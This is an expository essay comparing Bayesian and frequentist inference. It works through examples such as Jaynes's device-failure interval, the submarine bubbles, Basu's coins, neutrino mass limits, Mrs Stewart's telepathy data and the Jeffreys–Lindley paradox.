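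Choosing a prior by judgement often looks ordinary. In a discussion published in 1962 as *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*, one speaker rejected a uniform prior from 0 to 1 for a coin's bias. He suggested a prior concentrated near 1/2, such as one proportional to pᵃ(1 − p)ᵃ. With a = 500, the probability of heads on the next toss after 59 heads in 100 is 0.508. Most people who have handled coins would find that more sensible than the observed frequency of 0.59. The value 500 is a matter of judgement, since no symmetry argument produces it.

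Jaynes and Kadane would both ask for the facts behind that number. They differ over how to judge a case where two people agree on all the facts, but one still chooses 500 and the other 50. Jaynes's theory implies that at least one of the two people has made a mistake, but it gives no procedure for finding out which.

### When the data don't settle it

Bayesians often answer that differences between priors rarely matter, because the data outweigh them. In the 1959 lecture that opens *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*, Savage treated how evidence brings people to practically identical opinions as a central question of inference. Two people with different priors for a coin will agree closely after 10,000 tosses, but such agreement requires plenty of relevant data.

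Physicists searching for a rare decay often have no prior probabilities for its rate. Suppose they watch for a year and see no decays. If λ is the expected number of decays a year, the likelihood of this result is e^(−λ). They want the value that λ falls below with posterior probability 0.9, which depends on the prior they choose to represent their ignorance of λ.

| Prior for the rate λ | 90 per cent upper limit |
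|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.30 a year |
| Proportional to 1/√λ | 1.35 a year |
| Proportional to 1/λ | 0 |

The last prior, which Jaynes derived for rates, is useless here because it makes the physicists sure that the decay never happens. The uniform prior matches the frequentist limit. Kahrimanis suggests that physicists favour it because they usually report rates and vaguely feel that the rate is the natural quantity to use. He says some of them compromise by putting priors on the background and the instrument's errors but not on the disputed quantity. They accept priors on the first two because beliefs about those are seldom controversial.

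The prior for a parameter can also keep influencing the test of a point hypothesis however much data there are. The same can happen when the data bear on only part of the question. Suppose a chemist weighs the same sample a million times on a balance that may read too high or too low by a fixed amount. If she thinks the balance could be off by about 1 gram, she will still be uncertain of the sample's mass by about 1 gram. A colleague who trusts the balance to a tenth of a gram will be uncertain by only about a tenth of a gram, and more weighing would not bring their uncertainties closer together.

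## What a 90 per cent interval tells a scientist

A chemist weighs a sample on a balance that has no systematic error and gives normally distributed readings, and gets 70 grams with a standard error of 1 gram. The frequentist 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 68.4 to 71.6 grams, and the Bayesian 90 per cent *credible interval* is the same if she starts from a flat prior. For the frequentist, 90 per cent is the proportion of intervals that would contain the true mass if she repeated the procedure many times, while for the Bayesian it is the posterior probability that this sample weighs between 68.4 and 71.6 grams. Many scientists read a confidence interval as if it were a credible interval, which does no harm here because the two coincide.

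Loredo, in *The Promise of Bayesian Inference for Astrophysics*, calls such agreement a coincidence. It arises because the formula for the bell curve stays the same when the reading and the true value are swapped. In other problems the two schools can give different intervals, and Jaynes (1976), in *Confidence Intervals vs Bayesian Intervals*, set out to find which were better. He complained that textbooks warned readers against Bayesian methods, solved a few easy problems the frequentist way and never showed the Bayesian solutions.

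Jaynes worked out both the frequentist and Bayesian solutions to six common problems, from comparing the average lifetimes of two makers' components to locating the centre of a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. Each time he found the Bayesian method easier to apply and its result at least as good. He wrote that "No contrary example has yet been produced," and statisticians have treated this as a challenge ever since.

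### A safe time later than the first failure

The best known of the six concerns a device that contains a protective chemical. The device can't fail until the chemical runs out at time θ. After that it fails at a constant rate, lasting one more unit of time on average. Three devices fail at times 12, 14 and 16, and an engineer wants a 90 per cent interval for θ. Since no device can fail before θ, θ must be at most 12.

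The frequentist calculation that Jaynes criticised starts from the average failure time, 14. The average device fails at θ + 1, so the natural estimate of θ is 13. To get an interval, let T be the total time for which the three devices run after θ. Whatever θ is, the probability that T exceeds s is

e^(−s) × (1 + s + s²/2)

From this formula, T lies between 0.44 and 5.48 with probability 0.90, and no shorter range has that probability. The three failure times add up to 42, which equals 3θ + T, so θ = (42 − T)/3 and its interval runs from 12.17 to 13.85. Jaynes mistakenly printed these limits reflected about 13, as 12.15 to 13.83, but this doesn't affect his point. θ can't be later than the first failure, and every value in both intervals is, so neither interval can contain θ.

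The Bayesian calculation multiplies the three likelihoods. A failure at time t has probability density e^(θ − t) if t is later than θ, and 0 otherwise. The product is e^(3θ − 42) for θ up to 12, and 0 beyond that. With a flat prior, the posterior density is

3 × e^(3(θ − 12)) for θ ≤ 12

The posterior for θ is highest at 12 and falls by a factor of about 20 for each unit of time before that. The credible interval from 11.23 to 12 holds 90 per cent of the probability. A blog post, *How long will my machine last?* (2023), checks this by drawing 40,000 values of θ from the posterior, and 89.9 per cent of them fall in the interval. The credible interval is less than half as long as the confidence interval, and every value in it is possible.

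The confidence interval does have its stated coverage. If engineers repeated the test many times, 90 per cent of their intervals would contain θ. But in about 2.7 per cent of repetitions, the failure times would be so spread out that the whole interval came after the first failure. These cases are recognisable from the data and make up more than a quarter of the misses. In about 93 per cent of repetitions, the interval would include at least some impossible values of θ. Loredo calls this the problem of recognizable subclasses, in which a procedure performs well on average but badly on samples that one can identify from the data.

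### Whether frequentist theory allows the bad interval

A frequentist can reply that the engineer used the wrong statistic. The gap between θ and the first of the three failures exceeds g with probability e^(−3g), so it is less than 0.77 in 90 per cent of repetitions. The interval from 0.77 before the first failure to the first failure itself therefore has 90 per cent coverage, whatever θ is. For these data it runs from 11.23 to 12, the same as the credible interval.

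The earliest failure time is also a sufficient statistic, meaning that once it is known, the other two times give no further information about θ. This is because a device that has lost its protection fails at the same rate regardless of when the protection ended. The average mixes the earliest time with two that add nothing to it. Jaynes acknowledged that the two schools would have agreed if the frequentist had used the earliest failure.

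Both procedures have 90 per cent coverage, so coverage alone doesn't rule out the average. But Neyman also wanted an interval to include false values as rarely as possible, and the two procedures differ greatly on this criterion. The table gives the probability that each interval includes a particular false value.

| False value of θ | Interval from the average | Interval from the earliest failure |
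|---|---|---|
| Too early by 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Too late by 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.20 |

No procedure with 90 per cent coverage is less likely to include any given false value than the one based on the earliest failure. By Neyman's theory, the Bayesian interval is therefore the best one here, much as the largest of ten uniform measurements was a better basis for an interval than their average. Jaynes's example is a fair criticism of engineers who consider only coverage, and there were probably many of them in 1976, but not of the full theory. Loredo replies that Bayes' theorem led to the earliest failure without any search for a good statistic, whereas a frequentist has to know that one exists. This makes the Bayesian method more convenient and safer, but it doesn't prove that frequentist reasoning is unsound.

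Fisher had seen that coverage was not enough. Efron reports in *Bayesians, Frequentists, and Physicists* that Fisher thought an interval could be accurate without being correct. An interval is accurate if it has its stated coverage, as the interval from the average does.

### The same interval from close and scattered measurements

The Cauchy distribution is a harder case for the frequentist, because no single number summarises the data without losing information. The average of two Cauchy measurements is no more reliable than one of them. If the distribution has unit width, the 90 per cent interval based on the average extends 6.31 on either side of that average. Measurements of 3 and 5 average 4 and give an interval from −2.31 to 10.31, and so do measurements of −6 and 14.

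With a flat prior, the probability that this interval contains the centre is 0.997 for the first pair and 0.11 for the second. When the measurements are 20 apart, at least one must be a stray and the centre is probably close to the other, but the interval covers the empty middle.

A frequentist can repair this by *conditioning*. How far apart the two measurements fall doesn't depend on where the centre is, so he can consider only those repetitions in which they are as far apart as the ones he has. Among repetitions with a gap of 2, the interval contains the centre 99.7 per cent of the time, and among those with a gap of 20, only 11 per cent of the time. These are the same as the Bayesian's numbers, and the two methods agree whenever the unknown quantity only shifts or stretches a distribution and the Bayesian uses the matching ignorance prior. Jaynes could therefore claim that the best confidence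 interval for such a quantity, by a refined version of the frequentist's own standard, is the Bayesian one. Frequentists who condition can accept his theorem and keep their definition of probability, though Neyman's definition of coverage doesn't require them to condition.

A newer criticism of confidence intervals relies on the same gap in the theory. In *The Fallacy of Placing Confidence in Confidence Intervals*, circulated in 2014 and published in a journal in 2016, Richard Morey and colleagues argue that a narrow interval need not mean a precise estimate, and that the values inside it need not be the plausible ones. In their main example, rescuers look for the hatch in the middle of a sunken submarine 10 metres long. They see two bubbles, each rising from a random point along the submarine's length. The hatch lies between two such bubbles half the time, so the stretch between them is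 a 50 per cent confidence interval.

If the bubbles are 9 metres apart, they must have come from near the two ends, so the hatch is within half a metre of their midpoint. The interval is then 9 metres wide and certain to contain the hatch. If the bubbles are 1 metre apart, the hatch could be anywhere in a stretch of 9 metres, and the interval, 1 metre wide, has only an 11 per cent chance of containing it. So the interval is widest when the rescuers know most about where the hatch is. Again the frequentist can condition on the distance between the bubbles, which for bubbles 9 metres apart gives a 50 per cent interval half a metre wide, the same as the Bayesian's with a flat prior. The example shows that a stated coverage doesn't by itself justify any claim about precision, though many scientists read an interval's width as a measure of it.

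### When the scientist already knows a limit

Conditioning doesn't help with knowledge that comes from outside the data. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld considered a single measurement x that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and an unknown θ. The standard 95 per cent interval runs from x to 20x, so a measurement of 10 gives 10 to 200. If the scientist already knows that θ is at most 15, the interval shrinks to 10 to 15. She could have worked out that range without statistics, and it is certain to contain θ, yet its stated confidence level is still 95 per cent. The same happens with any measurement of 0.75 or more. Von Mises's interval from x to 10x has the same fault.

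Mayo, the philosopher who later developed severity, answered him in *In Defense of the Neyman-Pearson Theory of Confidence Intervals* (1981). She distinguished initial precision, the probability before the measurement that the procedure will produce an interval containing θ, from final precision, the probability that θ lies in the particular interval obtained. Neyman offered only initial precision, so a particular interval labelled 95 per cent can be certain to contain θ. She argued that calling the theory inadequate because it gives no final precision assumes the Bayesian conclusion.

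She also thought Seidenfeld had picked the wrong interval. A scientist who already has an upper limit needs only a lower one. The best such procedure gives a lower limit of x/0.95, so a measurement of 10 gives an informative interval, from 10.53 to 15. A Bayesian with a flat prior up to 15 gets 10.2 to 15.

Mayo's first point is right, and her second deals with Seidenfeld's example as he stated it. But her procedure can give an empty interval when the measurement is near 15, the largest possible value. A measurement of 14.5, for example, gives a lower limit of 15.26. In a footnote, she proposed replacing an empty interval with one that starts halfway between the measurement and 15. This keeps the coverage at 95 per cent or more, but the fix is not derived from the theory. Seidenfeld's own alternative was worse. It removed a stretch from the middle, leaving 10 to 10.05 and 10.58 to 15, although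 nothing in the data counts against 10.3, a value in the gap.

Background knowledge usually makes some values unlikely rather than impossible. One trial of an early-childhood programme estimated that it raised adult earnings by 42 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 2 to 82 per cent. Hardly anyone believes that such a programme could raise earnings by 80 per cent. A Bayesian with a flat prior gets the same interval, so she gains nothing over the frequentist. If she instead thinks that 95 per cent of such programmes change earnings by less than 20 per cent either way, her interval runs from about −10 to 26 per cent. The improvement depends entirely on the prior, so a reader who doubts the prior will want to see the original interval too.

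### Removing an unknown that nobody asked about

Frequentists have devised various ways to remove nuisance parameters, such as the uncertain background in the detector example, without summing over all their possible values as a Bayesian does. One of the most common is the *profile likelihood*, which uses only the nuisance parameter's best-fitting value for each value of the wanted quantity.

Loredo adapts an example from the statistician Debabrata Basu in which this goes badly wrong. A bucket holds 50 biased coins. Forty of them, one from each year from 1951 to 1990, are biased the same way, and the other ten are biased the opposite way and share one unknown date. The question is whether the majority favours heads or tails. Someone draws a coin that favours heads, which suggests that the majority does too. The coin's date is 1973.

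If the majority favours heads, the probability of drawing a heads-biased coin dated 1973 is 1/50, whatever the date of the minority. If the majority favours tails, it is 10/50 if the minority coins date from 1973, and 0 otherwise. The profile likelihood favours tails because its best fit is ten times as good as the best fit for heads. The Bayesian adds up the probabilities for all 40 possible minority dates, which gives 40 × 1/50 for heads and 10/50 for tails, so with equal priors the probability that the majority favours heads is 0.8. The profile likelihood goes wrong because it uses only the best-fitting date, and tails fits well for only one date out of 40.

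The example is decisive against using the profile likelihood automatically. A frequentist has his own reason to reject it here, since it would give the wrong answer 80 per cent of the time, whatever the date of the minority. He can also show, without a prior, that the rule "the majority is biased like the coin I drew" is right 80 per cent of the time. The profile likelihood usually works well with plenty of data and few nuisance parameters, but he has to check each case.

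Statisticians call the comparison of two groups with different unknown spreads the Behrens–Fisher problem, after Fisher and the German chemist Walter Behrens, who raised it in 1929. Suppose an engineer measures the strength of two samples from each of two alloys, and gets 80 and 82 for the first alloy and 50 and 54 for the second. She wants an interval for the difference between the alloys' true averages. The two unknown spreads are nuisance parameters.

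With flat priors for the averages and Jaynes's 1/σ prior for each spread, the Bayesian interval is simple to calculate when each group has two measurements. It is centred on the observed difference, 29. Half the gap between the two measurements is 1 in one group and 2 in the other, and the interval extends 6.31 times the sum of these on either side. The 90 per cent credible interval therefore runs from about 10 to 48.

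In one frequentist method with exactly 90 per cent coverage, the engineer pairs the measurements at random and treats the two differences as a sample. If she pairs 80 with 50 and 82 with 54, the differences are 30 and 28, and the interval is 22.7 to 35.3. If she pairs 80 with 54 and 82 with 50, the differences are 26 and 32, and the interval is about 10 to 48. The second interval is three times as long as the first, although the choice of pairing contains no information about the alloys. Frequentists therefore usually prefer an approximate method that the British statistician Bernard Welch published in 1947, whose coverage varies slightly with the unknown spreads.

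The Bayesian interval has its own fault by frequentist standards. Its coverage is never less than 90 per cent, but it is often longer than it needs to be. In this example, coverage is 90 per cent if one alloy is far more variable than the other, but 98.4 per cent if they are equally variable. Morey and colleagues suggested that the two kinds of interval might seem indistinguishable if scientists studied only normally distributed data. A commenter on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog objected that they had generalised from a single case, the interval for one average. The commenter was right, since the two kinds of interval differ here even when the alloy measurements are normal.

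### A squared mass below zero

Particle physicists have a reason to prefer the frequentist report when a quantity can't be negative. Efron calls this the "neutrino problem". The neutrino is a very light particle, and experimenters measure the square of its mass using the energies of electrons from decaying tritium, a form of hydrogen. If the true value is close to zero, random errors will push about half of the measurements below zero, although no real mass has a negative square. In 2025 the German experiment KATRIN published a best value of −0.14 squared electronvolts.

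Suppose an experiment finds −1.2 ± 2.0 in those units. A Bayesian who gives negative values no prior probability, and treats all others alike, gets a posterior average of 1.2. For one experiment this is more sensible than −1.2. But suppose 100 laboratories make equally precise measurements and the true value is zero. The raw results average zero, give or take 0.2. The Bayesian estimates are all positive and average about 1.8, however many laboratories take part. Anyone who averaged these estimates from journals would conclude that the neutrino has a mass. The frequentist therefore says that the laboratory should publish −1.2 ± 2.0.

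This is a good argument about what to publish, but a Bayesian has no need to average posterior estimates. She should multiply the 100 likelihoods and apply the prior once. If the raw average is exactly zero, this gives an estimate of about 0.16, which shrinks as more laboratories report. She needs each laboratory's raw result to do this, so both schools have reason to want the negative number published. Publishing only the estimate that includes the prior is a mistake, because combining 100 such estimates counts the same prior 100 times.

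Physicists also want an upper limit, but the simple frequentist recipe for one fails. It adds 1.28 times the error to the measurement, so that the limit lies above the true value 90 per cent of the time. In 1998 the American physicists Gary Feldman and Robert Cousins proposed the *unified approach* instead. For each possible true value, they ranked the possible measurements by how probable each is under that value, relative to its probability under the physically allowed value that fits it best. The table gives the 90 per cent upper limits on the squared mass.

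| Measured value | Simple limit | Feldman and Cousins | Bayesian, flat prior above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 ± 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| −3.0 ± 2.0 | −0.4 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

The simple limit in the second row is negative, so it excludes every possible mass. If the true value is zero, one experiment in ten will produce such a limit. The unified approach keeps exact coverage and never gives an empty interval, but a downward error still gives a laboratory a much tighter limit than its instruments justify. The Bayesian limit is less affected. However, it has the cube factory's problem, because it depends on whether the prior is flat in the mass or in its square. Cousins starts *Comments on Methods for Setting Confidence Limits* by reminding physicists that objective data alone can never determine the probability of a hypothesis.

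The Particle Data Group, an international collaboration that publishes the standard reference work on particles, doesn't choose between the frequentist and Bayesian schools. Its statistics guidance says that an estimate and its error serve nearly every purpose when data are plentiful, but no single kind of interval does so when data are few. An experimenter may report a confidence interval and then draw conclusions using a Bayesian prior, as long as readers can clearly tell the two apart.

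## How each side tests a hypothesis

An interval gives a range of values for an unknown quantity, but scientists often want to know whether a particular claim is true, such as that a drug has no effect. Frequentists test the claim with a p-value or a decision rule with known error rates. Bayesians calculate how far the data shift the odds between the claim and its alternatives. The two methods can conflict, with a frequentist rejecting a hypothesis that the same data favour by 15 to 1 in a Bayesian calculation.

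The Bayesian calculation is one step from Bayes' theorem. Write the theorem for a hypothesis H, write it again for a rival K, and divide one by the other. P(D) appears in both and cancels, which leaves

P(H | D) / P(K | D) = P(H) / P(K) × P(D | H) / P(D | K)

The left side is the posterior odds on H against K. The right side is the prior odds multiplied by the Bayes factor.

### One bad machine in eleven

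Jaynes preferred to add rather than multiply, so in *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* (1995), another draft chapter of his book, he defined the *evidence* for a hypothesis as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds on it. Evidence is measured in decibels, as loudness is. Even odds are 0 decibels, 2 to 1 is about 3, 10 to 1 is 10 and 100 to 1 is 20, and odds against a hypothesis give negative numbers. Jaynes guessed that 1 decibel is about the smallest change in plausibility that people notice. He also thought the scale made near-certainty easier to grasp, because it converts probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9999, which look alike, to about 30 and 40 decibels.

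Jaynes's main example follows one in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* by the British mathematician I. J. Good (1950). A factory has eleven machines. Ten make one defective part in six, and the eleventh makes one in three. Each machine fills its own boxes, but the boxes are unlabelled. An inspector picks a box and starts testing parts.

The prior odds that the box came from the bad machine are 1 to 10, or −10 decibels. A defective part is twice as probable from the bad machine as from an ordinary one, so each one adds about 3 decibels. A good part has probability 2/3 from the bad machine and 5/6 from an ordinary one, a ratio of 0.8, so each one subtracts about 1 decibel. If five of the first twelve parts are defective, the evidence is −10 + 15 − 7 = −2 decibels, and the probability that the box came from the bad machine is about 0.4.

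The inspector still has to decide what to do with the box. Jaynes suggested rejecting it if the evidence rises above 0, accepting it if the evidence falls to −13 (a 95 per cent probability that the box is ordinary), and otherwise testing another part. He said that probability theory does not set these levels, which depend on what each mistake and each further test would cost. Neyman and Pearson needed a similar judgement to choose a type I error rate.

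An ordinary machine produces five or more defective parts in twelve with probability 0.036, so a frequentist test rejects the hypothesis "this is an ordinary box" at the usual 5 per cent level. Yet the box is still more likely than not to be ordinary, because ordinary boxes are ten times as common as bad ones. Among 1,100 boxes, about 36 of the 1,000 ordinary ones and 37 of the 100 bad ones would show five or more defective parts in twelve, so about half of the rejections would be mistakes. Neyman would also have used the 1/11 proportion of bad boxes here, since it is a real frequency.

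### Fifty defective parts in a row

Suppose instead that the inspector tests fifty parts and all are defective. The formula gives −10 + 150 = 140 decibels for the bad machine, so the probability that the machine is the bad one is within about 10⁻¹⁴ of 1. No sensible inspector would believe this, because a machine that makes one defective part in three almost never makes fifty in a row. The formula fails because the robot considered only two possibilities. Jaynes compared the robot to a small child who believes whatever adults say.

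Jaynes therefore added a third hypothesis, that the machine has broken and 99 per cent of the parts it makes are defective, and gave it a prior probability of one in a million. The table gives the evidence for each hypothesis, in decibels, when every part tested so far has been defective.

| Defective parts in a row | Ordinary machine | Bad machine | Broken machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10 | −10 | −60 |
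| 3 | +1 | −1 | −39 |
| 7 | −11 | +10 | −17 |
| 10 | −22 | +2 | −2 |
| 11 | −27 | −2 | +2 |
| 15 | −57 | −21 | +21 |

For the first few parts, the broken machine is so improbable that the robot is in effect comparing the bad machine with an ordinary one, and each defective part favours the bad one. After seven parts, the broken machine is the main rival, and each further defective part lowers the evidence for the bad machine by nearly 5 decibels. So the same observation can raise or lower the probability of a hypothesis, depending on which alternative is most plausible at the time.

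### Testing without an alternative

Jaynes mainly objects that significance tests leave out the alternative hypotheses. Fisher reasoned, "Either an exceedingly rare chance has occurred, or the theory is not true." The encyclopedia entry *Statistics, Foundations of* points out that improbable data count seriously against a theory only if their probability under that theory is low compared with their overall probability, which includes their probability under rival theories. Any exact sequence of 100 tosses of a fair coin has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so a low probability alone is not a reason to doubt that a coin is fair.

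The rival hypotheses also need prior probabilities. Jaynes described a "sure-thing hypothesis", which states that exactly the observed sequence had to occur. It gives the data a probability of 1, about 10³⁰ times their probability under the fair-coin hypothesis. But there is one such hypothesis for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. If the whole family shares a prior of 1/2 equally and the fair coin has the other 1/2, the fair coin's posterior is also 1/2.

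Neyman and Pearson shared this complaint, which is why their tests include alternatives. Jaynes's objection therefore applies mostly to Fisher, but Fisher's kind of test can expose a gap in the list of hypotheses, which the robot's calculation does not. If the inspector's list contains only ordinary and bad machines, ten defective parts in a row have a probability of 0.000017 even under the bad-machine hypothesis, which fits them better. The inspector can infer from this low probability that his list is probably incomplete, while the robot's posterior for the bad machine keeps rising.

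Jaynes did want such a warning, and proposed one that names its alternative. His *psi-test* compares a hypothesis with the best-fitting one from the same family. *Hypothesis testing without Alternatives* (Schiffels, 2017), a population geneticist's blog post about Jaynes's book, applies the test to 55 heads in 100 tosses. A fair coin gives this result with probability 0.048, and a coin with a 0.55 chance of heads gives it with probability 0.080. With equal priors, the fair coin has a posterior of 0.38, and the two-sided p-value is 0.37. Schiffels would like scientists to report the posterior instead of the p-value. But before the tosses, nobody gave a probability of 1/2 to the coin having exactly a 0.55 chance of heads. With even prior odds on the fair coin, its posterior can't be lower than 0.38, whichever biased coins the rival hypothesis includes. The 0.38 therefore understates the case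 for the fair coin.

Jaynes also gave an example in which a popular test ranks two hypotheses in the wrong order. Someone tosses a thick coin 29 times and gets 14 heads, 14 tails and one landing on the edge. Ms A, who knows coins, gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.499, 0.499 and 0.002. Mr B, who has never seen a coin, gives each 1/3. The data are 480 times as probable on Ms A's hypothesis as on Mr B's. The *chi-squared* test divides the squared difference between each observed and expected count by the expected count, then adds up the results. A higher score means a worse fit, and the test gives Ms A 15.3 and Mr B 11.7. Nearly all of Ms A's score comes from the single edge landing, because her expected count for that outcome was only 0.058.

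Schiffels takes this as a reason to trust methods derived from first principles. But textbooks warn against using chi-squared when an expected count is far below 5, because its p-values are then poor approximations. A frequentist who calculates the probabilities exactly also prefers Ms A's hypothesis, under which the probability of at least one edge landing is 0.056, to Mr B's, under which the probability of one or none is 0.00012.

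### Counting results that didn't happen

Statisticians call a p-value a *tail area* because it includes the probability of results more extreme than the observed one. For 59 heads in 100 tosses, the p-value of 0.044 is the sum of 0.016, the probability of exactly 59 heads, and 0.028, the probability of 60 or more, which didn't occur. *Sir Harold Jeffreys’ (tail area) one-liner* (2016), a post on Mayo's blog, quotes the best-known objection to counting such results. Jeffreys wrote in 1939 that such a test may reject a true hypothesis because it didn't predict results that never happened, and added, "This seems a remarkable procedure." The English statistician Dennis Lindley read Jeffreys as showing that tail areas break the rules of probability, since they aren't probability statements about the quantity of interest.

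A frequentist replies that an experimenter who would reject fairness at 59 heads would also reject it at 60 or 70, so the tail area is the rate at which that policy wrongly rejects a fair coin. Counting the more extreme results also makes the p-value larger, and so makes the tested hypothesis harder to reject. This justifies the tail area as an error rate but not as a measure of how strongly 59 heads counts against fairness. Jeffreys's objection is strongest where the list of possible results depends on the experimenter's private plans, such as when to stop collecting data.

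### Mrs Stewart's 9,410 hits

Jaynes took from telepathy research an example with an extremely small tail area. In 1954 the English parapsychologists Samuel Soal and Frederick Bateman reported that Gloria Stewart had tried 37,100 times to name a hidden card, with a one-in-five chance of guessing right each time. Guessing would give about 7,420 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 77. She had 9,410, which is 25.8 standard deviations higher.

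In *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his book, Jaynes compares chance with the hypothesis that telepathy let Mrs Stewart succeed 25.36 per cent of the time, her observed rate. The data are about 10¹³⁶ times as probable on the telepathy hypothesis. Because nobody predicted 25.36 per cent, one could spread that hypothesis over all success rates above the 1/5 expected by chance, but this would divide the ratio by only about 140. Jaynes also warns against using the bell curve this far from its centre, because it would overstate the case against chance by a factor of more than 100 million.

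Jaynes put his prior for telepathy at −100 decibels, or one in 10¹⁰. If chance and telepathy were the only possibilities, the data would overwhelm that prior. He still didn't believe in telepathy after seeing the data, and he asked whether this was irrational.

Jaynes answered that the data have other explanations. Someone may have made mistakes in the records, Mrs Stewart may have used a small mirror, or the researchers may have left out her bad days or invented the whole experiment. He called all of these "deception", whether or not anyone intended it, and assumed that deception could produce the reported score as easily as telepathy could. The table uses an illustrative prior of one in a thousand for deception.

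| Hypothesis | Before the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | 0.999 | about 10⁻¹³³ |
| Deception | 0.001 | 0.9999999 |
| Telepathy | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁷ |

The report rules out chance, and nearly all of its probability shifts to deception. Telepathy also becomes 1,000 times as probable, which Jaynes doesn't mention, but its probability is still only one in ten million. More successes of the same kind couldn't raise it further, because deception and telepathy predict them equally well. Jaynes concluded that researchers who want to convince sceptics have to make deception seem less probable than telepathy to readers, and that more impressive scores don't do this.

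Other evidence supports a fairly high prior for deception in this field. The American statistician Diaconis (1978), who had worked as a magician, found that faults in such experiments are hard to recognise in the published record and often come to light only when skilled independent observers are present. He recommended that researchers regularly use magicians and psychologists as observers. Also in 1978, Betty Markwick published evidence that Soal had manipulated the records of an earlier star subject, Basil Shackleton.

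The same reasoning can make people reject a true report. As Jaynes noted, educated people in Laplace's youth dismissed stories of stones falling from the sky, until a fall at L'Aigle in 1803 left fragments that French scientists could study. When Jaynes and his student Larry Bretthorst announced a method of analysing signals that improved resolution by orders of magnitude, other researchers disbelieved them. He thought a claim of a 50 per cent improvement would have been more readily believed. They gave away their programs so that doubters could try the method on their own data, which made deception implausible.

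*Addendum on Statistical Inference and ESP*, a supplement to a computer science textbook, objects that scientists can't reserve this treatment for experiments they distrust. If the treatment is correct, every paper would have to state and justify a prior for its conclusion. An interesting paper would need a prior low enough to make its conclusion surprising but high enough to make it believable, and the addendum asks what principles could set such a prior. A Bayesian can answer that researchers should publish the Bayes factor and let readers supply their own priors. This works for comparing telepathy with chance, but researchers seldom include their own dishonesty among the hypotheses, so readers have to add it. A frequentist reaches a similar verdict without priors. The tiny p-value excludes chance, but the claim of telepathy has not passed a severe test, because cheating would have produced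 the same score.

### Ten thousand observations and a p-value of 0.05

Priors become harder to avoid when the hypothesis names one exact value, such as an effect of zero. Jeffreys (1935), in *Some Tests of Significance, Treated by the Theory of Probability*, complained that scientists call a difference significant when it exceeds "a certain rather arbitrary multiple" of its standard error, and looked for a criterion in probability theory. His method gives the exact value a positive prior probability, often 1/2, and spreads the rest over the other possible values.

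Suppose a scientist takes 10,000 measurements, each with a typical error of 1, and they average 0.0196. The standard error of the average is 0.01, so the result is 1.96 standard errors from zero, and the two-sided p-value is 0.05. The usual test barely rejects the hypothesis that the true value is zero.

In the Bayesian test, the alternative hypothesis is that the true value follows a bell curve centred on zero with a spread of 1. Statisticians call this a *unit-information* prior because it carries as much information as one measurement. If the true value is zero, the average should fall within a few hundredths of zero, and its probability density at 0.0196 is 5.84. Under the alternative, the average could easily fall anywhere from −2 to 2, so its density at 0.0196 is only 0.40. The Bayes factor is 5.84/0.40, or about 15 to 1 in favour of zero. Although an average of 0.0196 is somewhat surprising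 if the true value is zero, it is far more surprising under the alternative, which spreads its probability over a much wider range.

In the table, the result stays at 1.96 standard errors, so the p-value stays at 0.05, while the number of measurements changes. The last column assumes even prior odds.

| Measurements | Observed average | Bayes factor for zero | Posterior probability of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
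| 10 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.196 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 0.0196 | 15 | 0.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00196 | 147 | 0.99 |

Jeffreys knew of this conflict in the 1930s, and it became known as the *Jeffreys–Lindley paradox* after Lindley's 1957 paper on it. Bayesians conclude that a p-value of 0.05 has no fixed meaning as evidence, and that the number of standard errors needed to reject a hypothesis should rise with the amount of data. With the unit-information prior, an estimate starts to count as evidence against a true value of zero when it is 2.2 standard errors from zero for 100 measurements, 3.0 for 10,000 and 3.7 for a million.

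Frequentists reply that the result depends on the width of the prior. If the spread of the alternative is 10 instead of 1, the 10,000 measurements favour zero by 147 to 1. If it is 0.017, they favour the alternative by 2.1 to 1. An infinitely wide prior, the usual way to express ignorance, would make zero certain whatever the data. With plenty of data, widening a flat prior hardly changes an estimate, but it still changes the Bayes factor. So a scientist who can't say how large the effect would be if it existed can't report a Bayes factor.

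Part of the Bayesian case still holds despite this objection. Among bell curves centred on zero, the one with a spread of 0.017 is the least favourable to zero, and it gives odds of only 2.1 to 1 against zero. Even an alternative placed exactly at the observed 0.0196 gives only 6.8 to 1. With even prior odds, the probability of zero is therefore at least 0.13. Reading p = 0.05 as "only a 5 per cent chance that zero is true" overstates the evidence against zero, whatever the prior.

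Neyman and Pearson's theory can also avoid the worst of the conflict. If an effect of 0.1 is the smallest that matters, a scientist with 10,000 measurements can choose to reject zero only when the average exceeds 0.05, and both error rates are then about 3 in 10 million. An average of 0.0196 is far below that limit, so the scientist would not reject zero. The paradox arises when people keep the type I error rate at 0.05 however much data they have.

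Frequentists also reply that zero didn't deserve a lump of prior probability. Senn (2015) notes in *Double Jeopardy?* that much Bayesian work does without one. A widely cited paper on clinical trials offers four kinds of smooth prior, including a sceptical and an enthusiastic one. Scientists who choose between models, however, commonly do something close to what Jeffreys did. With a smooth flat prior, the true value has a 0.975 probability of being positive, given the 10,000 measurements. This matches the one-sided p-value of 0.025, so the paradox disappears. The result therefore depends on the lump as much as on the prior's width. A lump suits a physicist who tests an exact law of nature, and Jeffreys needed it to give general laws a nonzero probability. It is much less suitable for testing whether two schools have identical average marks, since they almost certainly differ a little.

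### The charge of ignoring base rates

Some philosophers have accused frequentists of a plain error in logic. Their example is a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that is wrong 5 per cent of the time for the ill and the healthy alike. Among 100,000 people, 95 of the 100 who are ill test positive, and so do 4,995 of the healthy. A randomly chosen person who tests positive therefore has only a 0.019 probability of being ill. Anyone who answers 0.95 commits the *base-rate fallacy* by mistaking the probability of the result given the illness for the probability of the illness given the result.

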